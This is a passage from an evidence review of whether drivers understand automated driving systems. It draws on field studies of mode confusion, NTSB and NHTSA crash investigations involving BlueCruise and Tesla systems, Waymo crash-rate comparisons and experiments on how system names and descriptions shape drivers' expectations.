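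The 18 owners with the best final scores had improved by 15 to 25 points on average, depending on how confident they were, while the other 19 had become slightly or clearly worse. Some of this difference would appear even if nobody had learned anything, because the researchers grouped owners by their final scores. Anyone who did unusually well on the last test was likely to end up in the better group and to appear to have improved.

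After six months, the owners knew more than the "weak" group in the foundation's earlier simulator experiment and less than the "strong" group. Carney and colleagues took this to mean that six months of use had helped, but less than a short, thorough lesson. However, the weak group had scored 47% on questions about limits, and the new owners already scored higher than that in week 1, when they had more than half of their final lead. The comparison with the strong group is also unfair to the owners, because the researchers had chosen that group's members partly for what they already knew.

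Twenty-seven of the owners then drove in the simulator, with the same obstacles as the earlier groups. They reacted later than the strong group to the slow motorcycle and sooner than the weak group to the drifting car. Their response to the roadworks did not differ clearly from either group's. Test scores did not predict the owners' reaction times, which Carney and colleagues attributed to the small sample. Nobody had tested the owners' reactions when they bought their cars, so the study cannot show whether six months of use made them quicker.

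Ordinary owners may learn even less. People who agree to answer questions every week for half a year are probably more conscientious than most, and the repeated tests may have prompted them to look things up. However, the test may have underestimated what some owners knew, because it had one set of correct answers for many different cars. An owner who correctly answered that their car reliably detected motorcycles at the edge of the lane would have lost a mark.

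### Limits that never come up

Normal driving shows people what a car can do far more often than what it cannot do. In *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers’ First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025) studied how this affects what people know about Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system. Twenty-nine people who had never used a Level 3 system answered a questionnaire before they received any information about Drive Pilot, after a short instructional video, and after using the system on a German motorway.

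The drivers began with accurate ideas about the main functions but had many gaps and misconceptions about the limits. The video made their knowledge more accurate and more complete. The drive made it more accurate again but less complete, particularly for limits they had not encountered on the road. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth concluded that knowledge of rare limits fades quickly without reinforcement.

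The drive may not have caused this loss. Everyone watched the video before driving, so they might have forgotten the same things in the same time without driving. A comparison group that watched the video but did not drive would have shown whether the drive was responsible. Forgetting may also be less dangerous at Level 3 than at Level 2, because a Level 3 car asks the driver to take over.

Beggiato found something similar with adaptive cruise control, a much simpler system. In the simulator experiment in *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, limitations that drivers did not experience tended to drop out of their mental models, and their situation awareness was worse by the second drive. Beggiato then had 15 beginners drive a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. According to Carney and colleagues, the drivers learned a great deal on the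 first drive, and their learning levelled off after the fifth, at about 115 miles. They still seemed less aware of limits they had not experienced.

Drivers learn faster when they experience rare events. In the four-session simulator study *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, drivers who experienced only routine events needed all four sessions to reach the understanding that others reached after one session with both rare and routine events. No one arranges such events for owners on public roads, and most owners would not want to encounter them unexpectedly.

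Drivers can sometimes work out a limit they have never encountered. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* (Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025), ten people in Iowa each commuted in a Tesla Model S for a working week. All owned cars with adaptive cruise control, but none had used Autopilot. The researchers trained them over two sessions to operate the car and told them to use Autopilot only on the divided highway between Cedar Rapids and Iowa City. Nine then agreed to an interview about what the car would do in situations that the training had not covered, most of which they had not encountered.

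Eight of the nine drivers knew they should not use the system on icy roads, mainly because the car could not detect the lane markings. Only two knew it would not respond to roundabouts, junctions or red lights. Four thought it could handle all three, one thought it could handle all but junctions, and two said they did not know.

The drivers may have done better on ice because they had watched the car follow painted lines all week and could imagine what would happen if snow or ice covered the lines. A highway commute gave them no such clue about traffic lights. A person who can follow a bend at 70 mph can also see a red light, so drivers could naturally assume the car can too.

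The interviews show that drivers can still have large gaps in their understanding after a week of use, but nine people are too few to show how common those gaps are. The true share of such drivers who would answer correctly about junctions and red lights could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. The researchers did not interview anyone before the week began, so they could not tell what the drivers had learned during it. A driver who uses Autopilot only on a highway, as instructed, also has little need to know what it does at a roundabout.

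### When an update changes the car

The four commuters expected the Tesla they had borrowed to stop at red lights, but its older version of Autopilot did not do this. Their expectation would have been roughly right for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Manufacturers can now change what a car's automated system can do after someone has bought the car, as Lucid did when it added hands-free driving to the Gravity.

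If an owner does not hear that an update has added an ability, the result may just be that they step in unnecessarily. An update that makes the car worse at handling a situation is more dangerous, because the owner has good reason to trust the car there. An update could also change who is in control. If lane centring used to stay on when the driver steered to one side of the lane but now switched off, an owner who had correctly learned the old rule might let go of the wheel while the system was off.

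Frequent updates also leave drivers less time to learn about a system's failures. In an invented example, a car has a failure that occurs once per 10,000 km on average, and its owner drives 1,000 km a month with the system on. Over a year, the owner has about a 70% chance of meeting the failure at least once (1 − e^(−1.2)). If each monthly update replaces the failure with a different one that is just as rare, the chance of meeting any particular failure before it disappears is about 10% (1 − e^(−0.1)). The owner would meet just as many failures on average, but what they learned from each would soon be out of date. Real updates, though, usually leave much of a car's behaviour unchanged.

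Software updates are a plausible reason for drivers to misunderstand their cars, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Carney and colleagues tested owners repeatedly for six months but did not compare their answers before and after an update. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply by asking owners to predict their car's behaviour shortly before an update and again a few weeks later.

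### Cars with two levels of automation

The closest field test of functional complexity comes from a car with two levels of automation, because the driver has to learn two sets of rules and keep track of which applies. In *Who's in charge?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020) had 20 people drive such a car around the San Francisco Bay Area for about 90 minutes during rush hour. A Level 2 system was always available. In dense traffic, the car also offered a Level 4 mode in which it appeared to drive itself while a test driver in the back operated it with hidden controls. The researchers told participants beforehand who was responsible in each mode.

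Only two of the 20 participants felt responsible at Level 2 but not at Level 4, as the researchers had intended. Most felt responsible in both modes. Ten mentioned being in the driver's seat as a reason for feeling responsible at Level 4, and four mentioned being able to switch the system on and off.

The 10% figure overstates the drivers' confusion. Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of What?*, analysed interviews with the same 20 people and found that all of them knew that Level 2 needed their constant attention and that Level 4 left them free to read or watch videos. Someone can know this and still feel legally or morally responsible for a car they switched on. The dangerous mistake is to feel free of responsibility at Level 2, and at most two participants gave a reason for feeling less responsible there. However, several were unsure how much control they had at Level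 2, and one found sharing control "confusing".

The participants had more trouble with the systems' limits. Some thought that the Level 4 mode could recognise traffic lights and signs, which it could not. Others thought that the Level 2 system needed vehicles in front and alongside, a condition that applied to Level 4. This confusion between the systems is better evidence for step (a) than the 10% figure, because drivers cannot mix up the conditions for two systems if their car has only one. But nobody drove a car with a single level for comparison, and all the participants were using these systems for the first time. The sample was also small, so even if the 10% figure is taken at face value, the true share could be anywhere between about 1% and 32%.

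In *Mind Over Matter*, a later study in Gothenburg, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) counted the mistakes that 16 drivers made in a similar car with Level 2 and Level 3 modes. The drive took about 45 minutes, and Level 3 was available only on certain stretches of a city highway. All the drivers had adaptive cruise control in their own cars, and the researchers had explained both modes to them.

| Type of mistake | Cases | Drivers who made it |
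|---|---|---|
| Doing something unnecessary or inappropriate | 37 | 5 |
| Confusing the modes | 25 | 8 |
| Failing to do something the car had asked for | 2 | 2 |

The most common type of mistake is the least informative, because five people accounted for all 37 cases. Some of these were attempts to switch on Level 3 where it was not available, which would do no harm if the car refused. Mode confusion affected half of the drivers. Some kept holding the wheel and watching the road at Level 3, which was unnecessary but safe. Others let go of the wheel at Level 2 because they thought it was hands-free.

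Two drivers misunderstood a request to take over from Level 3. They moved their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons to take control, because they thought the car was warning them about how they were holding it. The Level 2 system did give warnings about hands on the wheel, so they may have applied a Level 2 rule to Level 3. If so, each system might have been easy enough to understand on its own.

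Novakazi and colleagues also tried two displays, including one designed to explain the modes more clearly. Drivers made 33 mistakes with that display and 31 with the other. The researchers traced most of the unnecessary actions to beliefs drivers already held, such as what they had read about automated cars or how their own cruise control worked. One driver expected the Level 3 system to work in the city because of what they had read, although the system was a prototype the researchers had built for the study.

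If the researchers are right about the causes, many of these mistakes had little to do with the complexity of the car. But the researchers had to assign each mistake one main cause, even though they believed the causes overlapped. Sixteen drivers are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the clearer display, and the researchers had not set out to measure its effectiveness.

*Perception’s Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) combines these two road studies with a survey of over 2,000 drivers in four countries and a seven-month study of 132 cars in Gothenburg. Novakazi argues that the more modes a car has, the less likely its driver is to understand them fully. This is an inference from earlier research, as none of the four studies compared cars with different numbers of modes.

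According to the analysis, drivers base their understanding on preconceptions, experience with other cars, trust and the way the car drives, among other things. Drivers generally felt safer the smarter the system seemed. This fits the Skövde researchers' idea that people respond to a car's apparent intelligence, but the finding comes from interviews and does not show that one impression caused the other.

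Drivers can lose track of which mode the car is in, even when the only options are automated and manual driving. Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 people using a Level 2 car on a public highway. The drivers often switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the controls, and some then thought the car was still driving itself. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, also saw mode errors in videos of people using Autopilot on the road.

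Airline pilots made the same kind of mistake in far more complicated cockpits. A single mode change that is easy to miss can cause it, so mode confusion can happen even in a car with few modes. Extra modes give a driver more changes to miss, but how many the driver misses also depends on the controls and the feedback.

### Near misses and heavy use

Most of these drivers had researchers in the car or knew that an interview was coming. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020), by Kim, Song and Doerzaph, gives a better picture of everyday behaviour because it uses recordings of 50 people who drove their own partially automated cars for 12 months. The automation was on in 47 of the drivers' 235 safety-critical events.

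In 57% of those 47 events, or about 27, drivers were misusing the automation, such as by doing something else, taking their hands off the wheel or using it on roads other than highways. In another measure of what went wrong, the system did not react in 13% of the events, or about six.

These counts do not show how much of the misuse came from misunderstanding, since drivers who know a system's limits may misuse it too. It would also help to know how often the same people misused the automation when nothing went wrong. If they misused it 57% of the time then too, misuse would not have made an event more likely.

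The counts also do not show that automation made driving more dangerous. It was on in 20% of the events, but the share of all driving done with it on is unknown. The 20% would be reassuring if that share was half and worrying if it was a tenth. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) reports that people new to automation used Level 2 for 63% of their highway driving time in Teslas and 57% in BMWs, most of all in slow stop-and-go traffic. But these were different drivers in different cars, so their figures cannot be used as the missing share.

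Heavy use shows that people find a system convenient and have had many chances to watch it work, but not that they understand its limits. An owner might switch the system on for 95% of trips because they know exactly when to step in, or because they have not yet seen it fail. The share of trips also does not measure how much driving the system did, since an owner could use it for only five minutes of each trip. Owners who have had a bad fright may stop using the system, so the remaining heavy users may have had unusually good experiences with it.

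Long experience can also change how closely people supervise the automation. In a survey reported in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), regular users said they were more likely to eat or text while driving with the automation on than with it off. They may have judged correctly that they rarely needed to intervene, but a driver who is texting can still miss the moment when intervention is needed.

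## Crash investigations and safety records

Recordings of everyday driving contain few serious crashes, so most evidence about fatal crashes comes from official investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that determines the probable causes of transport accidents, investigated two crashes from 2024 that involved Ford's BlueCruise. In both, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at over 70 mph. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or swerved, and three people died in total.

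### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the speed limit was 70. A Honda CR-V was standing in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had avoided the Honda moments earlier with a quick lane change. The Ford hit the Honda, whose driver died. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the Texas legal limit.

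The Ford's driver had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column tracked his gaze, and alerts prompted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for between 1 and 1.6 seconds each. In between, he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and then 0.2 seconds. He told police he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

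Ford's software warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It therefore recorded the driver as attentive just before the crash, although the NTSB worked out that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A third driver swerved around the two cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Mach-E then struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stationary cars died, one while standing beside the Elantra and the other while getting out of it.

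The NTSB estimated that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found traces of cannabis. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car warned her to look at the road. The monitoring system recorded her looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds, but a photograph from its camera shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

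Investigators put someone else in the same position in another Mach-E. Whenever that person looked at a phone held above the steering wheel, the system recorded them as looking at the road ahead.

Speed also reduced her chances of avoiding the crash. The Elantra would have been in view for about five seconds at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. The Ford stored only two seconds of sensor data from before the impact, so the NTSB could not tell whether the swerving car had hidden the Elantra for part of that time.

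### Why neither car braked

Both cars were above Ford's 65 mph threshold, so their cruise control would not have braked for a stationary vehicle. Automatic emergency braking has no such threshold, but it acts only when the combined camera and radar data indicate a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away. The software gave the detection a confidence score of 0, but emergency braking required a 5. The San Antonio car did not save the equivalent data, so it is unclear whether it detected the Honda.

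Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at such high speeds. It also said its software accounted for the risk that false detections would cause unnecessary braking, and it believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

The manual did not specifically mention any difficulty with stationary vehicles. It stated that emergency braking worked for both moving and stationary vehicles, from 3 mph up to the car's top speed. It also warned that the system might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night, that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and that drivers had to watch the road. An owner who read all of this carefully could still reasonably have concluded that the car would brake for a stationary vehicle.

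This is good evidence that a limit can be hidden from drivers, but weak evidence for step (a), the idea that added functions make limits harder to understand. The 65 mph threshold is part of the cruise control and would have been just as hard to discover in a car without lane centring or hands-free mode.

### Misunderstanding or inattention

The NTSB blamed both crashes on distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia, it also blamed alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to restrict it as contributing factors. In San Antonio, the contributing factors were the car's inability to respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the road. Overreliance can come from inattention as well as from a false belief about the system, so these findings do not show what the two drivers believed.

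The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver understood BlueCruise's functions and limitations. He had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when speaking to Ford after the crash. However, NTSB investigators never interviewed him. He could have known how to use hands-free mode without knowing that the car did not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph, especially since the manual did not mention this.

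There is even less evidence about what the Philadelphia driver knew. The NTSB could not determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise, and the car was registered to someone else with the same surname. Yet the NTSB later states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash, which goes further than its evidence supports. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, which could reflect a false belief or just loose wording. The NTSB thought she had probably held her phone where she did to avoid alerts. If so, she understood the monitoring quite well, but people also hold phones in that position in cars that have no camera.

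Both drivers were clearly inattentive, and either could also have had a false belief about the car. If the San Antonio driver had known about the 65 mph threshold, he might have looked up more often, or he might have read the map anyway, as people do in ordinary cars. He apparently never recognised the Honda as a stopped car, unlike the drivers in test-track crashes who watched an obstacle and waited for the car to react. The Philadelphia crash is even weaker evidence of a false belief, since a driver who has drunk that much can easily hit a stationary car without any automation.

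Neither driver had much reason to expect a stopped car on a fast, quiet road at night. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people briefly viewed road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A driver who glances quickly at the road could therefore miss a stationary car even with no false beliefs about the automation.

The NTSB's earlier investigations of partial automation also found inattention. In a 2016 Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, but the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total. Before a 2018 crash at Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB did not consider unfamiliarity a factor in any of these cases. But it investigates only a few road crashes, so its cases cannot show how often misunderstanding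 contributes to the rest.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB thought that instructions and warnings had limited effect, and that designing cars to keep drivers engaged would work better. In its six new recommendations, it did not ask Ford to explain the car's limits better.

It asked Ford to make the monitoring system add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road ahead. It also wanted emergency braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and tighter limits on speeding. Ford's optional speed assistance let drivers set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the limit, so the Philadelphia driver could have gone through the roadworks at 65 mph even if she had switched it on.

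The NTSB's other recommendations were for the government. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to require better driver monitoring, fuller recording of automation data and automatic crash notices to manufacturers. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds for automation. In letters sent on 14 April, NTSB (2026) asked both bodies and Ford to reply within 90 days.

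A separate US rule should make the limit less dangerous, even if drivers never learn when the car might fail to stop. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, by day or night, and at least start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before impact if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

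### The closed Autopilot investigation

NHTSA looks for safety defects across many crashes and can seek a recall. Its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot (EA22-002) closed in April 2024 and covered software that Tesla has since changed. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and identified three patterns among 467 of them. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet roads. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, the steering function.

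NHTSA concluded that Tesla's Autopilot had weak checks on drivers' attention and few limits on its use. It found that this combination created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

This finding supports the claim more directly than the NTSB's findings do, because it links crashes to drivers' expectations. But NHTSA relied mainly on crash data and the system's design, and did not test what the drivers believed. Many of the 211 frontal crashes could have involved people who knew Autopilot's limits but were looking elsewhere.

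The 111 accidental switch-offs are more specific evidence of mode confusion. They fit the IIHS survey in which most Autopilot owners wrongly thought lane centring would stay on if they steered within the lane. But some of these drivers may have noticed the change and lost control anyway.

Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million cars and add more prominent alerts. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

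### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (EA26002) concerns a limit that the car is supposed to detect and report. The system depends on cameras, and sun glare, fog or airborne dust can degrade their view. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

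NHTSA's (2026) summary of the new investigation lists one death and one injury. The agency is assessing whether the software can detect that visibility has become too poor and alert the driver in time to respond. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports nine crashes by then, only three of which a Tesla update might have prevented. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers 3,203,754 cars, that NHTSA found the system failed to warn drivers in common conditions such as glare and fog, and that the agency suspected Tesla of under-reporting crashes.

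Drivers who see glare cannot tell how badly it has affected the cameras. Someone who has received warnings on other days could reasonably take the lack of one to mean that the cameras are working. Tesla's manual lists bright light among the things that can interfere with the system, but a driver who has read it may still not know when the car has reached that limit.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage. Some concern a 2024 change to the alert for degraded performance, which went from red to yellow and lost its sound. NHTSA also wants material related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". The agency thinks the document may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras alone. Tesla began removing forward radar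 from its cars in 2021.

NHTSA also listed 15 marketing claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implied more automation than the system provides. One was that Full Self-Driving could drive in a blizzard. If owners believed that, their misunderstanding would come from advertising rather than the car's complexity. But NHTSA had only asked questions at this stage. To show that the claims contributed to a crash, it would need evidence that the driver had heard and believed them.

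Tesla had until 12 August to reply. It did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the upgraded investigation in March, TTNews reported. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA decides whether to close a case or seek a recall.

### Wrong speed limits in Belgium

Full Self-Driving can also give drivers wrong information about the road. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) describes a test of about 400 km in July 2026 by Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The car broke the limit on most of the 30 km/h roads tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. Its screen showed that it had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but often gave the limit as 50 km/h. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal, although the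 group found it generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

A driver can check the displayed limit against the signs, so this mistake is easier to notice than a blinded camera. But a driver who missed the sign might believe the screen. The group did not test how drivers responded to the car, so the results do not show how many people would be misled. Three days of driving is also too little to show how the system performs across Belgium.

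Tesla did not respond to questions from Reuters. Earlier in September, it had said in a published study that cars using the system do not speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. That could be consistent with the Belgian result if most drivers on those roads also go well above 30 km/h. The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system, called it "a learning system" and said the driver "remains 100% responsible". RDW, the Dutch regulator that had approved it in April, said it would consider the group's findings.

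### Crash reports without a denominator

Crash investigations leave out the trips on which drivers looked away and nothing happened. Researchers need crash rates to find out whether automation makes driving more dangerous, but the data reported under US rules are not enough to calculate them.

Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule covers crashes involving a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35.

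This does not mean that Tesla's systems are 70 times as dangerous as Ford's, because Tesla was better able to detect crashes. It learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data sent by the cars, whereas Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company.

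An invented example shows how misleading the totals can be when two systems are equally safe:

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven with the system on | 1 billion miles | 200 million miles |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 1 |
| Actual crashes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share the maker learns about | 90% | 10% |
| Reported crashes | 900 | 20 |

Maker A reports 45 times as many crashes because its customers use the system more and it detects more of their crashes. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the distance driven with automation on, but the 2021 rule requires them to report only crashes. Even with the distances, a fair comparison would have to account for where people use the systems. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so comparing a system used mostly on motorways with all manual driving would make the system look safer than it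 is.

Missing details also make individual reports hard to interpret. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed a central reservation and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but the published version was redacted and contains too little to determine whether the driver misunderstood the system, was distracted or tried to intervene.

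Crash reports can still reveal a recurring weakness. NHTSA is investigating comma.ai's driver assistance software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). Together with the BlueCruise cases, these crashes suggest that more than one maker's system has trouble with stationary vehicles. They do not show whether people using openpilot crash more often than they would without it.

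### Crash rates with partial automation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing all the crashes of cars that have partial automation with those of similar cars that don't, because they then don't need to know when the system was on. The NTSB describes a 2024 IIHS study by Cicchino that did this for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The comparison cars did have crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. After controlling for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, the study found that partial automation had not lowered the crash rate. In 2024, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims, also found no clear additional benefit from partial automation.

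The lack of a benefit is not evidence of harm. If drivers' poor understanding of partial automation caused many extra crashes, cars that had it should have crashed more often, unless the automation prevented about as many.

A moderate effect would be hard to detect this way, however. If people used the system for 10% of their driving and were 30% more likely to crash while it was on, the car's overall crash rate would rise by only 3%, assuming the risk per mile is otherwise constant. The cars in the IIHS study are also fairly old, and their systems did much less than Full Self-Driving does. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether more capable systems are more dangerous.

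Automatic emergency braking reduces crashes, according to research cited by the NTSB. It does not depend on drivers' understanding the way automated driving systems do, because it adds a safeguard without taking over steering or speed control.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis are a way to study complex automation without a supervising driver. Handling junctions, pedestrians and other city traffic takes far more complex software than following a motorway lane, but nobody in the car has to know when the system will fail.

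*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study published in July, compared Waymo's crash rate per mile with that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report many minor incidents involving driverless cars that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. The researchers therefore read the incident descriptions and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Across all Level 4 vehicles in the data, only 22% of crash involvements met or might have met this standard.

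| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The largest difference was in the type of crash that killed three people in the BlueCruise cases. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind less often, which suggests that their driving does not regularly surprise the drivers behind them.

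The researchers' judgements add some uncertainty, but they would have had to miss about two of every three relevant Waymo crashes for the overall difference to disappear. Human drivers also fail to report some crashes that they should, which would make the human rate look too low. But that rate includes people who were drunk, tired or driving badly maintained cars, so a sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder for Waymo to beat.

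Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the driverless vehicles they studied, but their result is strong evidence against the idea that more complex automation is necessarily less safe. They did not test whether added functions cause trouble when a driver has to supervise them. Waymo's cars also differ from private cars in their sensors and maintenance, so the absence of a supervising driver may explain only part of their record. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also handles city streets, but its driver still has to catch its mistakes, so Waymo's low crash rate is not evidence that Tesla's system is safe.

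## Names, manuals and training

After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB doubted that instructions and warnings would achieve much. Researchers have tested this by varying what people learn about a system before they drive, then checking what they know and how they drive. A lesson can improve drivers' knowledge without changing their driving, and in one simulator study the reverse seems to have happened.

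### What a name suggests

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports an IIHS telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two of five names of Level 2 systems, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe with the system on. The interviewers did not mention the car brands or describe what the systems did. Drivers were more likely to think each activity was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% for ProPILOT Assist and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist. Fewer drivers thought this was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, although of the two, only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving.

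About 800 people heard each name, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 15 percentage points. But the survey could not separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from the effect of the product's reputation. Many people had probably seen Autopilot in the news by 2018, and some would have known it was Tesla's. Few had driven a car with any Level 2 system, so their answers are weak evidence of what owners believe.

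### One system, two descriptions

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) invented two names for the same system so that an existing name's reputation would not affect the results. All 90 participants, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car before, drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise and its badges hidden. Half learned about the system as "DriveAssist" and half as "AutonoDrive".

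The DriveAssist material stressed the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive material stressed capabilities and convenience. Both were accurate and included the important safety information. The AutonoDrive video showed a driver smiling with her hands behind her head, and its narrator read the limitations quickly and in a flat voice.

Participants then drove about 31 miles on a motorway. Partway through, the car reached the end of its mapped area and handed back control without advance notice.

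| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system did not respond to vehicles at the sides | 44% | 84% |
| Knew after the drive that it did not respond to vehicles behind | 69% | 89% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 23% | 6% |

People can know their own role and still have a wrong idea of what the car will do. Before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to act. But the AutonoDrive group expected more of the car in all eight collision scenarios in the questionnaire, including one with a deer walking towards the lane.

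Drivers were allowed to take their hands off the wheel, so the extra hands-free time shows confidence rather than misuse. The slow responses are more worrying but less certain. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet on the experiment (2020) attributes them to the description, but the groups did not clearly differ in the researchers' main test, which used a cut-off of 4 seconds (p = 0.22).

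Both groups had the same car, so its functions cannot explain why one group understood it less well. This weakens any argument that drivers' confusion shows a system is too complex, since advertising could have caused it. The experiment does not show how much the name alone contributed, because the wording, pictures and tone of voice also differed between the groups.

The effect of the cautious description partly wore off during half an hour of smooth driving. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight bend rose from 27% to 62%. This group also became more confident in the car in five of the eight collision scenarios, and by the end it differed clearly from the AutonoDrive group in only three. People came to expect more of the car even in situations it had not faced.

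A description can also affect how people respond in an emergency, at least at Level 3. In a German simulator study summarised by Singer and Jenness, Körber and colleagues gave drivers an introduction designed to raise or lower their trust. Drivers given the trust-raising version looked away from the road more, responded more slowly to a critical request to take over and were more likely to crash. Russell and colleagues found no such delay in their Level 2 experiment. The description may have had more influence at Level 3 because those drivers were free to look away until the car signalled them to take over.

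### Manuals, videos and demonstrations

According to DeGuzman's *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), drivers mostly learn about these systems by trial and error and from the owner's manual. Car dealers are an unreliable alternative. Singer and Jenness cite a study in which researchers posed as customers of six brands in the Boston area, and many salespeople gave them inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical systems.

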